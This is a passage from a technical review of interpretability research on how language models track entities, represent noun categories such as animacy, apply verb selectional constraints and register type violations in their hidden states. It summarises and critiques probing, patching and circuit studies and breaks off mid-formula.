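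In "Remove the jar from Box 2", CodeLlama marks "jar" with what Tang and colleagues call a remove tag, which makes "jar" less likely relative to other objects, whichever box the text asks about. A probe could read the tag at "jar" and, even more accurately, at the box number, but the model didn't use the tag there. When the researchers erased it at the box number, the model still left out the jar, while erasing it at "jar" brought the jar back.

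A tag that does not depend on the box should cause predictable mistakes, and it did. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The only hat is in Box 3, but the text removes it from Box 0 and then asks about Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 and then asks about Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
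| The text takes a peach out of Box 1, puts it in Box 0 and then asks about Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag corrected 66% of CodeLlama's mistakes with the hat and 73% of its mistakes with the pills. It corrected only 24% of the mistakes with the peach, where the model also has to get the order of events right.

The pills are the most informative case for entity tracking because they are two entities with the same name and category. When one is removed, the model often treats both as removed, so in these cases it is tracking the word rather than the individual entities. The probes can't show whether the model also tracks categories, because each was trained for a particular object. A probe for "something edible is in this box", trained on some foods and tested on others, would test this more directly.

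Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied a different change, a swap. Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. After the text swaps the contents of R and S, the model must say what R contains. It could update the contents of both boxes right after the swap, or it could keep the original labels (0 for R and the rabbit, 1 for S and the sock) and change only the label it searches for when it answers. In the second case, the model would start with label 0 for R, switch to label 1 and find the sock where the text first mentioned it.

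The results support the second account. Patching the full stop after the swap sentence mainly affected the answer for one box, while patching the colon after "Answer" affected the answers for all three. Oh and Demberg then searched for the attention heads responsible. In Gemma 2 9B, they kept 38 of the 672 heads and replaced the output of the rest with averages. The model got 89% of the answers right, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. They found similar circuits in three other models.

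Label matching describes Gemma 2 9B well but two Llama models only partly. An attention head finds earlier tokens by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier one. In the Gemma model, changing the label in the query redirected attention to the other box and its object. Changing the labels in the keys did the same, and making both changes cancelled the effect, as it should if the head matches labels. In the Llama models, changing the query did little, and the two changes together didn't cancel.

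In the rabbit example, patching the attention of one group of heads raised the score of "rabbit" when the right answer was "sock". Nothing in the circuit appears to block this shift from a garment to an animal. But the question was which "item" is in the box, and both are items. If the question were which animal is in the box, patching might be less effective at shifting a model that used categories toward "sock".

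### Assembling statements from hidden states

Feng and colleagues combined probes for content with their binding labels to turn a text into a list of statements, such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos). They call this a propositional probe. Each text describes two people and gives their names, countries, occupations and favourite foods.

A separate probe for each of these four domains reads the hidden state at every token. The country probe has one vector for each country on its list and takes the dot product of each vector with the hidden state. If the highest dot product exceeds a threshold, the probe outputs the corresponding country; otherwise, it outputs nothing. An output gives the token both a value, such as Laos, and a category, country.

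The method next connects each country, occupation and food to a name by comparing the binding parts of their hidden states and picking the name with the higher similarity. As a simplified example, suppose there are two binding dimensions, with Alice at (3, 0), Bob at (0, 3) and Laos at (2, 1). The dot product with Laos is 6 for Alice and 3 for Bob, so the method produces LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

The researchers trained the probes only on simple template sentences, then tested them on new template sentences, on short stories with the same facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. The table gives the percentage of texts for which all six statements were right, and the percentage for which each domain probe found the right set of values.

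| Text | All six statements | Names | Countries | Occupations | Foods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Stories | 55 | 99 | 92 | 88 | 85 |
| Spanish translations | 26 | 92 | 88 | 74 | 58 |

The Jaccard index is a more lenient measure than requiring all six statements to be right. It divides the number of correct statements by the number of different statements in the probe's list and the true list combined. If one of six statements is wrong, the index is 5/7, or 0.71. The averages were 0.99 for templates, 0.90 for stories and 0.78 for Spanish. When the researchers replaced the binding dimensions with random ones, the score for templates fell to 0.33. Guessing between the two names would give the same score, since three right out of six makes 3/9.

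Information read from the hidden states was sometimes more accurate than the model's own answers. When the instruction "Always answer the opposite" was placed before the templates, asking the model directly gave a fully correct list for only 7% of texts, compared with 98% for the propositional probe. The method may therefore be useful for monitoring what a model writes. However, when a text included three people, the similarity scores no longer reliably separated the second person from the third.

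The category in these statements comes mostly from the researchers' list of countries. To build the country probe, the researchers subtracted the average of all the country vectors from each one. This removes whatever the countries have in common, including any general direction for "country", so the probe identifies Laos as a particular entity, not as a country.

The method also builds in the type constraints by pairing each domain with exactly one relation, so a country always produces LivesIn and an occupation always produces WorksAs. Given "Greg lives in a nurse", it could only produce WorksAs(Greg, nurse), which would turn a type violation into a sensible statement even if the model's hidden states contained signs of the mismatch.

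### Stories that change a category

A story can give an entity a different property from the one it has in reality, and a model then has to keep track of both. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, used texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." In Qwen2.5 3B, they found a set of at most four directions that controls which colour the model gives. Directions found for one kind of context, such as a belief, also worked for others, such as fiction or the past. The model seems to store the colour separately from a marker for the context where it applies. However, the main experiments changed only colours, which don't affect an entity's category, so they don't show whether the model handles a change of category in the same way.

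Some stories change what kind of thing an entity is, as when a peanut falls in love. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, tested ten models on stories from psychology experiments on people. The original experiments measured the N400, a brain response that is stronger when a word doesn't fit the meaning of what came before. Hanna and colleagues measured the models' surprisal at the same words.

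In one set of 60 stories, a nurse talks to either a sailor or an oar that has been in a boating accident. At the first mention, "oar" had much higher surprisal than "sailor". By the third, surprisal for both words had fallen steeply to similar levels. In people, the difference in the N400 had disappeared by then. A small but statistically significant difference remained in most of the models, though not in the three LLaMA models, which were among the largest.

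Surprisal for "oar" could fall just because the word had occurred before. Another set of stories avoids this problem by measuring surprisal for a new word at the end. A diamond tells a girl that it likes to eat erasers and sing songs, and the story then calls it either "foolish" or "valuable". All ten models gave "foolish" the lower surprisal on average, and the larger ones did so in over 90% of stories. Without the story, "valuable" had the lower surprisal.

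In a third set, a peanut has a big smile and is then amazed at its luck, because it has won the jackpot. Each sentence uses different words that require a person, so the model can't copy them. Surprisal at these words fell slightly from the first sentence to the second when the subject was a peanut, but stayed level or rose when the subject was a "fellow". Surprisal remained higher for the peanut than for the fellow, though the gap was smaller in stronger models.

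These results show that the models' predictions adapt to the story, but they don't locate a changed category inside the model. Once the story has mentioned a smile and a jackpot, "elated" is a likely word whoever the subject is, so a model could predict it while ignoring the peanut. Hanna and colleagues mention a simple model, built by other researchers, that works this way. To find a changed category, one could train a probe for animacy on ordinary nouns and apply it to later mentions of the peanut, after the story has shown that it is alive. If the probe's output changed, patching the later hidden state into a neutral sentence about a peanut could show whether the model uses the new category.

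Hanna and colleagues reduced the role of context by using 10,000 very short openings, such as "The boat snored and started to". They compared the predicted next words with those for "The boat started to" and for the same opening with a human subject. In every model, the extra verb made the predictions more like those for a human. In the OPT models, and more weakly in the LLaMA models, the predictions became closer to those for the human subject than to those for the opening without the extra verb. Verbs for mental activities had a somewhat stronger effect than verbs for physical ones.

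Even here, "snored and started to" could make "dream" more likely after any subject. But the noun still affected the prediction. LLaMA 7B's top prediction was "walk" after "The kilt commented and started to", but "ring" after "The telephone sighed and began to".

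## How a verb or a question sets the kind of thing that may follow

A type constraint involves both a noun's category and the requirement that the rest of the sentence places on the noun, often before it appears. After "The victim was examined by the", a reader expects a person, such as a doctor or a detective. After "The capital of France is", the reader expects a city. A model that applies such constraints should raise the scores of words across the whole expected category, not only the few that often follow these phrases. It should also apply each constraint to the right noun, because "examined" requires a person as the examiner but allows almost anything to be examined.

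### Verb preferences in BERT

BERT learned to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. In *How Relevant Are Selectional Preferences for Transformer-based Language Models?*, Metheniti, Van de Cruys and Hathout (2020) took sentences such as "the film tells the story of that trial", hid "story" and recorded the probability BERT gave it. People had separately rated how plausible "story" is as the object of "tell". If BERT has learned which nouns fit each verb, nouns with higher ratings should get higher probabilities.

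The researchers blocked BERT's attention to different parts of the sentence to isolate the verb's contribution. They did the same for adjectives, isolating the noun's contribution instead. The table gives Kendall's correlation between the ratings and the probabilities. The correlation is 1 if the two have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated.

| What BERT could attend to | Subject of a verb | Object of a verb | Adjective of a noun |
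|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Everything except the verb (or noun) | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Only the verb (or noun) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| No words at all | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

These correlations are weak. At 0.29, BERT would rank two word pairs in the same order of plausibility as the raters about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Still, hiding the verb almost eliminated the correlation for objects, though it had less effect for subjects. This shows that BERT does use the verb to predict its object.

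BERT's probabilities correlated best with the human ratings when BERT could attend only to the verb. Metheniti and colleagues take this as evidence of the verb's importance, but the raters had seen the word pairs without any sentence, so the correlation should be highest when the rest of the sentence is hidden from BERT too.

The low correlations aren't good evidence against type constraints either. The sentences came from real web pages, which seldom contain type violations, so most of the comparisons were between acceptable nouns. For example, people rated "customer" and "management" about equally plausible as objects of "blame", but BERT gave "customer" a much lower probability. Frequency also affected the results, since common adjectives such as "new" and "small" got high probabilities almost everywhere. Testing the constraint itself requires comparing categories instead of single words.

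### A circuit for animate and inanimate nouns

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, made this comparison with pairs of sentence openings that differ only in the verb. "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" favours an inanimate cause, such as a flash. They measured the preference with logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities:

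LD(x) = (1/|A|) Σ logit(a | x) − (1/|I|) Σ logit(i | x)

Here x is the opening, A is a set of 401 to 450 animate nouns such as "officer" and "farmer", and I is a set of similar size containing inanimate nouns for things such as events, substances and artefacts. LD is positive if the animate nouns score higher on average. Averaging over so many nouns reduces the influence of particular associations, such as the one between manoeuvring a ship and "captain".

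A model passed a pair if LD was positive after the first opening and negative after the second. Guessing would pass 25% of pairs. Of the 9,532 pairs, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 3B each passed about 50%, Gemma 3 4B 46% and Qwen3 4B 45%.

The strict criterion may partly explain why these pass rates seem low for such a basic distinction. A model that generally gives words for people a higher probability than words for things after "by the" fails even when the verb shifts the probabilities in the right direction. The verbs in the second openings also don't exclude people, since an attacker can blind a victim and a judge can block an appeal. "The appeal was reviewed by the" and "The appeal was blocked by the" were among the pairs with the smallest differences in LD. By contrast, LD in GPT-2 was 3.74 higher after "The house was planned by the" than after "The house was battered by the", so the odds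 of a typical animate noun over a typical inanimate one were about 42 times as high.

Punzo and colleagues then searched for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that is enough to produce the behaviour. The components are attention heads and MLPs. An MLP is the small neural network in each layer that processes each token's hidden state separately. The connections are called edges. The researchers estimated how much each edge affects LD, then ran the model on the "blinded" opening while giving the highest-ranked edges the activity they have in the "examined" one. The result is the circuit's faithfulness:

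Faithfulness = (LD_patched − LD_blinded) / (LD_examined − LD_blinded)

If LD is 1.5 after "examined", −0.5 after "blinded" and 1.2 with the edges patched, faithfulness is (1.2 + 0.5)/(1.5 + 0.5), or 85%. The patched edges then account for 85% of the difference in LD between the two verbs.

In Qwen, 1.74% of the edges were enough to reach 85%, while the other models required between 7% and 13%. Random sets of the same number of edges scored 86 to 94 percentage points lower. Repeating the search with different samples of pairs produced nearly the same circuits. The researchers searched for circuits using only pairs the model had passed, so the circuits don't explain why it fails on the others.

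A much smaller group of edges was essential. When the researchers gave the top 20 edges the activity from the wrong opening, faithfulness fell to between 0.01 and 0.06. None of the many other groups of 20 highly ranked edges they tried lowered it below 0.58. After removing the top 20, they searched again and found no backup circuit.

Even so, the 20 edges may not be specialised for animacy. The two openings differ only in the verb, and one of the most important edges runs from the input to the first MLP. Giving that edge the wrong verb could disrupt anything that depends on the verb. A useful control would change the same edges and measure a different effect of the verb, such as whether "eaten" still favours foods and "sharpened" still favours tools.

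### From the verb to the next noun

The vectors for the two groups of verbs are separate before the first layer processes them. These input vectors don't depend on the surrounding words, so the model has learned the difference as a property of each verb. Word co-occurrence could explain this, since verbs like "examined" appear near words for people more often than verbs like "flooded" do.

The first MLP ranked first or joint first among the components in every model, but it has little direct effect on LD, and the largest direct effects come mostly from later MLPs. Punzo and colleagues suggest that the early MLP prepares information about the verb, attention carries it to the end of the opening, and later MLPs turn it into a preference for one category of noun. The attention patterns were nearly the same for both kinds of verb, so the heads seem to attend to the same places but pass on different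 information. The researchers call this account preliminary because they haven't identified what the components represent.

Punzo and colleagues also tested whether the circuits work on other material. They took some new openings from BLiMP, a collection of English minimal pairs such as "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" and "Amanda was respected by some picture". Hanna and colleagues had found that models choose the right BLiMP sentence as often as people do in the active voice, and slightly less often in the passive (80% against 86%). Punzo and colleagues combined the BLiMP openings with the nouns from their original test, the openings from that test with names of people and things, and the BLiMP openings with those names. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the full model, then of the circuit alone.

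| Model | New openings, same nouns | Same openings, names | New openings, names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 85 / 95 | 100 / 69 | 86 / 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89 / 91 | 100 / 89 | 94 / 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 92 / 70 | 100 / 83 | 84 / 47 |
| Qwen3 4B | 84 / 33 | 100 / 79 | 94 / 52 |

Most of the circuits still worked when only the openings or only the nouns changed, although Qwen's small circuit did badly with new openings. When both changed, all four circuits did far worse than the full models, so the models must use other components for this task. Names may need partly different components because they follow "by" without "the". A separate search using the original openings with names found circuits that shared 40% to 70% of their edges with the original circuits.

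"Animate" also covers only people in these experiments. The researchers left out animals and words for groups such as "committee", so the results can't distinguish being a person from being able to examine things.

The category of a noun can also affect the construction that follows it. English speakers can say "the boy that the dog is chasing" or "the boy who is being chased by the dog", depending partly on which participants are animate. Li, Cong and Francis, in *Beyond Binary Animacy*, compared these choices with the surprisal of several models. DistilGPT-2 came closest to the human preferences, while GPT-Neo and BERT had rigid biases. Li, Cong and Francis also identified attention heads in GPT-2 Small that carry the effect of animacy on the choice between active and passive, in a 2026 study summarised by Punzo and colleagues. Attention heads were much less important than MLPs in Punzo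 and colleagues' own circuits, so a model may use animacy differently when choosing a construction and when choosing a noun.

### Questions about facts

A model could complete "The capital of France is" by retrieving "Paris" in one step, or by first determining that the answer is a capital and then finding which one. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested this in four models by copying the hidden state at the last token of one prompt into another, one layer at a time. The prompts covered eight relations, including "capital of", "language of", past tenses and opposites. In each example below, the correct completion of the receiving prompt is "Paris".

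| Copied from a prompt about | What the copied state changes | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| The language of France | The relation | French |
| The capital of Japan | The country | Tokyo |
| The language of Japan | The relation only | French |
| The language of Japan | The relation and the country | Japanese |

Agarwal tested every second layer. The onset of each effect was defined as the first tested layer where copying produced the expected answer in more than 40% of cases, provided copying at the next tested layer did too.

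| Model | Number of layers | Onset for the relation | Onset for the country or other entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The relation came first in every model, and it still did with thresholds from 20% to 50%. The size of the gap is less certain, because raising the threshold from 40% to 50% reduced it from 12 layers to 4 in Llama 3.2 3B.

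In some tests, the two prompts differed in both relation and country. For example, a state was copied from "the language of Japan" into a prompt about another property of France. At the layer that best transferred the relation alone, copying gave answers like "French" in 79% to 86% of cases and answers like "Japanese" in at most 11%. The copied state therefore contained something like an instruction to name a language, and the receiving prompt supplied the country. At later layers, answers like "Japanese" became more common than answers like "French".

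The model has information about the country from the start, but that information reaches the last token late. When Agarwal replaced the hidden state at the word "France" with one from "Japan" in an early layer, the answer changed in 90% to 100% of cases. Replacing the state at the last token in those layers changed the answer in only about 2% of cases. A probe at "France" would find the information many layers before it could affect the answer from the last token.

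These results show that the relation takes effect before the particular answer, but they do not show whether the model selects a category of answer. In the country prompts, each relation has its own category, because capitals are cities and "language of" always gives a language. A state that represented only "a language" would change "Paris" to "French" just as well as one that represented "the language of this country". Relations whose answers share a category could separate these two possibilities, such as Australia's capital, Canberra, and its largest city, Sydney. If copying a middle-layer state from "the largest city in Australia is" into "the capital of Australia is" changed the answer to Sydney, that state would have to contain more than the category "city".

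Other evidence suggests that a model can choose the right category without the right answer. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, sorted the answers of GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models by how the models probably reached them. They counted an answer as a guess if it had a valid type, such as a place for a question about location, but wasn't among the model's top three answers for at least five rewordings of the question. They collected about 3,000 such guesses for each model. A model that completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" has met the type constraint without knowing anything about Adam Doe, though it may only be repeating a word that often follows "was born in".

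Saynova and colleagues found that models relied heavily on late MLPs at the last token when they guessed or answered from cues such as a Swedish-sounding name, and more on middle-layer MLPs when they recalled facts. In Punzo and colleagues' circuits, late MLPs also had the largest direct effect on the category of the next noun. Late MLPs may therefore supply something of the right kind when a model has no particular answer, but neither study tested this. Saynova and colleagues included only guesses of a valid type, so their data can't show how often models give an answer of the wrong kind.

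Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. In the middle layers, attention brought information about the country, artist or actor to the last token. MLPs then raised the scores of all three of the model's eventual answers, including any it had already given, and later layers lowered the scores of those already given.

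The model seems to retrieve a set of candidates and then choose among them, and a type constraint could work the same way. But Yan and Jia measured scores only for the three answers and the subject of the question. When a model lists cities in the United States, the scores of Lyon and Osaka may also rise before information about the country rules them out. If they rose more than the scores of songs and films, that would be evidence that the model narrows the candidates to cities before it narrows them by country.

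### Which noun the constraint applies to

A verb restricts the noun in a particular role, wherever that noun appears in the sentence. In "The doctor examined the laptop" and "The laptop was examined by the doctor", the doctor is the agent, the one who does the examining, but is the subject only in the first. Punzo and colleagues' openings always required the agent after "by", so a model could pass by associating "examined" with people. Comparing "The laptop was examined by the" with "The doctor examined the" would be a stricter test, because both use the same verb but only the first requires a person next.

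*A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (Lee, Nair and Feldman, 2024) tested seven models from the GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa families on sentences from experiments on people. It used three kinds of change to the sentences.

| Change | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the participants | which customer the waitress served | which waitress the customer served |
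| Change the verb's form | The hearty meal was devoured | The hearty meal was devouring |
| Replace a participant | which illustrator the author had hired | which readers the author had hired |

Among these examples, only the change of verb form creates a type violation, because a meal can't devour anything. Customers, waitresses, authors and readers are all people, so the model has to use something other than their category.

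For each pair, Lee and colleagues subtracted the verb's surprisal in the plausible version from its surprisal in the implausible one. In every model, the difference was largest for the changed verb form. Replacing a participant had a larger effect than swapping the two, and GPT-2 Small was not sensitive to swaps. The size of the verb-form effect may have little to do with the meal's category, because "devoured" and "devouring" are different words and one may be more common after "was". People's initial brain responses are equally insensitive to swapped participants and changed verb forms, which suggests that the models process these sentences differently than people do.

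Linear probes trained to classify sentences as plausible or implausible from the hidden state at the verb gave similar results. When participants were swapped or replaced, probe accuracy was close to chance in GPT-2 Small, about 70% in GPT-2 Medium and BERT-large, and between 80% and 90% in RoBERTa-large. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the verb form was changed, but that task only required recognising the ending "-ing".

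Lee and colleagues also looked for the attention head that attends most from the verb to its subject. In GPT-2 Small, this head gave the subject an average weight of 0.53 and the object less than 0.20, whether or not the sentence was plausible. They conclude that the model can tell the roles apart but makes little use of them when it predicts the verb. The evidence that it can tell them apart is indirect, because they chose the head for its attention to subjects and didn't intervene on it. In "the waitress served", the subject also comes right before the verb, so a head that attends to nearby nouns would show the same pattern.

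When the participants belong to different categories, a model may not need to track roles. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Kauf and others in which models reliably preferred plausible events, such as "The teacher bought the laptop", to their reversals only when one participant was animate and the other wasn't. That preference could come from a general expectation that people act on things.

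Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, used sentences in which either person could plausibly act on the other. They compared "The lawyer saved the author" with its passive, "The author was saved by the lawyer", and with its reversal, "The author saved the lawyer". People rated the passive as more similar to the original. In BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B, the reversal's hidden state was more similar to the original's, so grammatical form affected overall similarity more than roles did.

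A small part of the hidden state could still encode roles. To check, the researchers wrote 1,200 sentences in 12 constructions, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They subtracted one sentence's hidden state from another's and trained a linear classifier on the difference to decide whether the two sentences had the same giver and receiver. They found little evidence that the classifier could do this.

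But this classifier could fail even if the hidden states encoded roles clearly. Suppose one number in the hidden state is +1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. Subtracting one sentence's number from another's gives 0 if the giver is the same, and either +2 or −2 if it isn't. A linear classifier on this difference has a single threshold, so it can't put 0 on one side and both +2 and −2 on the other. A probe that identifies the giver in each sentence separately would be a better test.

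The same study did find attention heads in BERT whose weights reflected the roles across different constructions. Denning and colleagues could analyse attention only in BERT, because the analysis required a model that attends to later words as well as earlier ones. They conclude that models can extract roles, but that roles influence the models' hidden states less than they influence people's judgements.

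Model size may change how these mechanisms work. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) examined four models with 0.4 million to 57 million transformer parameters and found MLP neurons that respond selectively to particular roles. In the smaller models, neurons for agents helped with the task, but in larger ones they interfered with other roles. All four models are smaller than those in Punzo and colleagues' study, where the circuits for animacy also differed in size and in how well they transferred.

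## Where a type violation registers inside the model

A left-to-right model gives each word a probability before reading it. The word "sunlight" is improbable after "The baker near the school bakes", and an expectation about what gets baked is enough to make it so. If the mismatch leaves a trace once the model has read "sunlight", that trace must be in the hidden states at that word or later, because the states at the earlier words are the same when the sentence ends in "bread".

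Researchers have found some evidence that type violations leave a trace in a model's hidden states, but they have not yet found a dedicated violation signal. The trace could be general, with hidden states looking unusual after a type violation just as they do after other odd text. A dedicated signal would be active whenever a word is of the wrong kind for its place and inactive otherwise.

### Minimal pairs for animacy

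Several of these studies use BLiMP, the collection of minimal pairs that Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built to test models on English. Two of its 67 sets of 1,000 pairs test animacy. The bad sentences are like "Amanda was respected by some picture" in the passive set and "The eye visited Irene" in the active set. The good sentences have a person in the same role.

A program generated the pairs from templates and a vocabulary of over 3,000 items, which the researchers had labelled with the features needed to enforce selectional restrictions. Twenty people judged five pairs from each set, and a set stayed in BLiMP only if most of them agreed with the label on at least four of the five pairs. GPT-2 gave the good sentence a higher probability in 77% of the passive pairs and 80% of the active ones.

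The bad sentence has an inanimate noun where the good one has a person, so a method that compares the two may detect the inanimate noun rather than its mismatch with the verb. Sentences such as "Amanda was impressed by some picture" would be a useful control, because a picture can impress someone. The phrase "some picture" is also slightly odd with any verb, and the method may detect that instead. More generally, *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's templates for producing sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings.

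### How unusual the hidden states are

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, looked for anomalies without training a probe on labelled errors. They used BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 12 layers and 768 numbers in every hidden state. At each layer, they collected the hidden states for 1,000 ordinary English sentences and fitted a multivariate Gaussian to them. This describes the states as a cloud with a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how far the cloud spreads in each direction. The score of a new hidden state y is

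G = −log p(y | μ, Σ)

Li and colleagues call this score surprisal, but it measures how unusual a vector is, not how improbable a word was. "Anomaly score" is a clearer name for it here. Writing out the Gaussian gives

G = ½d² + ½(D log 2π + log|Σ|), with d² = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

D is the number of dimensions, and d is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far y is from the centre relative to the cloud's spread in that direction. Within a layer, the second term is constant, so a higher score means a greater distance.

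Suppose two uncorrelated dimensions have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the centre is at (0, 0). The states (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the centre by ordinary distance, but the first is one standard deviation away and the second is four. Their d² values are therefore 1 and 16, and the second state's anomaly score is 7.5 higher.

A sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Li and colleagues measured the gap between good and bad sentences by dividing the average difference in score by the standard deviation of the differences. For example, if bad sentences score 6 points higher on average and the standard deviation is 4, the gap is 1.5.

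The method worked fairly well on BLiMP as a whole. At RoBERTa's layer 11, the bad sentence had the higher score in 83% of pairs, though the Gaussian was fitted only to ordinary text. Li and colleagues then applied the method to 12 sets of pairs, some from BLiMP and some from experiments on people.

| Kind of anomaly | Example | Where it stood out in RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong form of a word | These casseroles disgusts Kayla | from layers 3 to 4 |
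| Violated selectional restriction | The plane sailed through the air and laughed on the runway | mostly from layer 9 |
| Implausible event | Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime | at no layer |

One set of selectional violations, 70 sentence pairs from an experiment by Pylkkänen and McElree, was an exception and stood out in early layers, as the wrong word forms did. In one pair, "The pilot flew the airplane after the intense class" becomes a violation when "amazed" replaces "flew". Li and colleagues don't know why these violations stood out early, and they suggest that the real division may not be between grammar and meaning.

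Word frequency is one possible reason that verbs like "amazed" stand out in the lower layers. In those layers, rare tokens are far from the centre of the distribution of token representations and get high anomaly scores whether or not they fit the sentence, so these verbs would stand out if they were rarer than the ones they replaced. This is only a guess, since experiments of this kind usually control for frequency.

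The late effect also appeared only in RoBERTa. In BERT and XLNet, the wrong word forms stood out, but the selectional violations didn't. The next table compares two ways of choosing the good sentence in each pair. One uses the anomaly score at the model's best layer, and the other hides the word that differs and compares the probabilities of the good and bad words. The figures are percentages of correct choices, where guessing gives 50%.

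| Bad sentence, shortened | RoBERTa, anomaly score | RoBERTa, word probability | BERT, anomaly score | BERT, word probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plane laughed on the runway | 91 | 98 | 53 | 100 |
| The hamster entertained a backpack | 94 | 100 | 56 | 100 |
| The pilot amazed the airplane | 93 | 95 | 73 | 95 |
| The cats won't bake the food | 84 | 100 | 68 | 96 |
| Amanda was respected by some picture | 77 | 75 | 64 | 79 |

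BERT always gave the acceptable word, such as "landed", a higher probability than the unacceptable one, such as "laughed", yet its hidden states for the bad sentences looked hardly more unusual than those for the good ones. These results are compatible because the input doesn't contain the unacceptable word when BERT predicts a masked word, so BERT can favor the acceptable one from the context alone.

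The anomaly score could also miss a clear signal, because it adds up distance in all 768 dimensions. If the hidden states followed a Gaussian exactly, d² for a single token would average 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. A violation that moved the state by three standard deviations along one direction would add only 9 to d² on average, yet a linear probe for that direction would separate states with and without the violation with an AUC of about 0.98. The results for BERT therefore don't rule out a violation signal, and the results for implausible events don't show that RoBERTa is insensitive to plausibility. RoBERTa gave the usual defendants a higher probability than "sheriffs" and similar words in 94% of pairs, while its anomaly scores were right in 49%.

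### A late difference in Phi-2

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *In Machina N400*, looked for a similar effect in the 32 layers of Phi-2. They wrote 1,520 sentences with the same pattern. Half ended in a suitable noun ("The baker near the school bakes bread") and half in an unsuitable one ("The baker near the school bakes sunlight"). At each layer, they averaged all the numbers in a sentence's hidden states into a single number and trained a linear probe on that number alone. In five-fold cross-validation, the probes did better than chance at layers 18 to 30 and best at layer 22, with an AUC of 0.723.

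The late onset resembles RoBERTa's. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou also compare it to the N400, a human brain response that appears about 400 milliseconds after a word that doesn't fit. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) cites related evidence that surprisal calculated from deeper layers better predicts the N400, while surprisal from shallower layers better predicts fast measures such as how long readers look at a word. But this doesn't show that models and people detect type violations in the same way, and the number of layers a model has applied isn't a measure of time.

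Averaging each hidden state into a single number makes the early layers hard to interpret. If a violation raised one value in a hidden state and lowered another by the same amount, the average wouldn't change, even if a linear probe could easily detect the pattern. The weak results before layer 18 could therefore be due to the measure rather than the model.

The positive result may only show that the probe can separate two groups of nouns, regardless of the verb, because the hidden states in each pair differ only at the final noun. In the published examples, the unsuitable nouns include "sunlight", "gravity", "electricity" and "whispers", and the suitable ones include "bread", "murals", "vegetables" and "books". The unsuitable nouns may be rarer or more abstract. The sentences also varied in length by one or two tokens, which could shift the average if one group of nouns tended to split into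 more pieces. A good control would be a sentence such as "The physicist near the school measures sunlight", where the signal should disappear if it reflects a mismatch.

The same noun could also occur in both the training and test sentences, because the researchers generated the sentences from a list that gave each profession one verb, one suitable object and one unsuitable object. They mention this risk. A probe with only one input can't memorise a list of nouns, so the problem is less serious than it was for the probes in Hewitt and Liang's experiments. But if the 1,520 sentences contain only a few dozen different final nouns, the evidence is much weaker than one would expect from that many sentences, and the AUC could be quite different for new nouns.

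Every violation was in the last word, so the study doesn't show whether a violation earlier in a sentence, as in "The laptop bought the teacher", has the same effect or can still be detected at later words. Not every bad sentence contains a type violation, either. "The doctors at the market cure unicorns" has an object of the right type, because unicorns are animals even though they don't exist.

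Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou also measured how many dimensions the hidden states occupy at each layer, using the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λᵢ is the variance along one direction. The ratio is 4 if four directions share the variance equally and 1 if one direction has all of it. For sentences with violations, the ratio was up to 1.9 higher than for sentences without them in the first six layers, the same at layer 12 and slightly lower after that. The researchers suggest that the model first explores ways to interpret the odd word and then settles on one. A simpler explanation for the early difference is that the unsuitable nouns were more varied. The researchers reported no significance test for this measure.

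### A search for features that detect violations

*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (Hardy and Padó, 2026) tested directly for a dedicated violation signal: sparse autoencoder features that become active at an error and lower the sentence's probability. The test builds on a theory in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025), which relates a sentence's probability to both its message and its grammaticality. The two sentences in a minimal pair have nearly the same message, so a difference in their probability should mostly reflect grammaticality.

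They used six models, GPT-2 Small, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen3.5, and examined four layers in each. For each feature j, they calculated a sensitivity score from BLiMP's pairs:

Φⱼ = average over all pairs and tokens of (zⱼ in the bad sentence − zⱼ in the good sentence)

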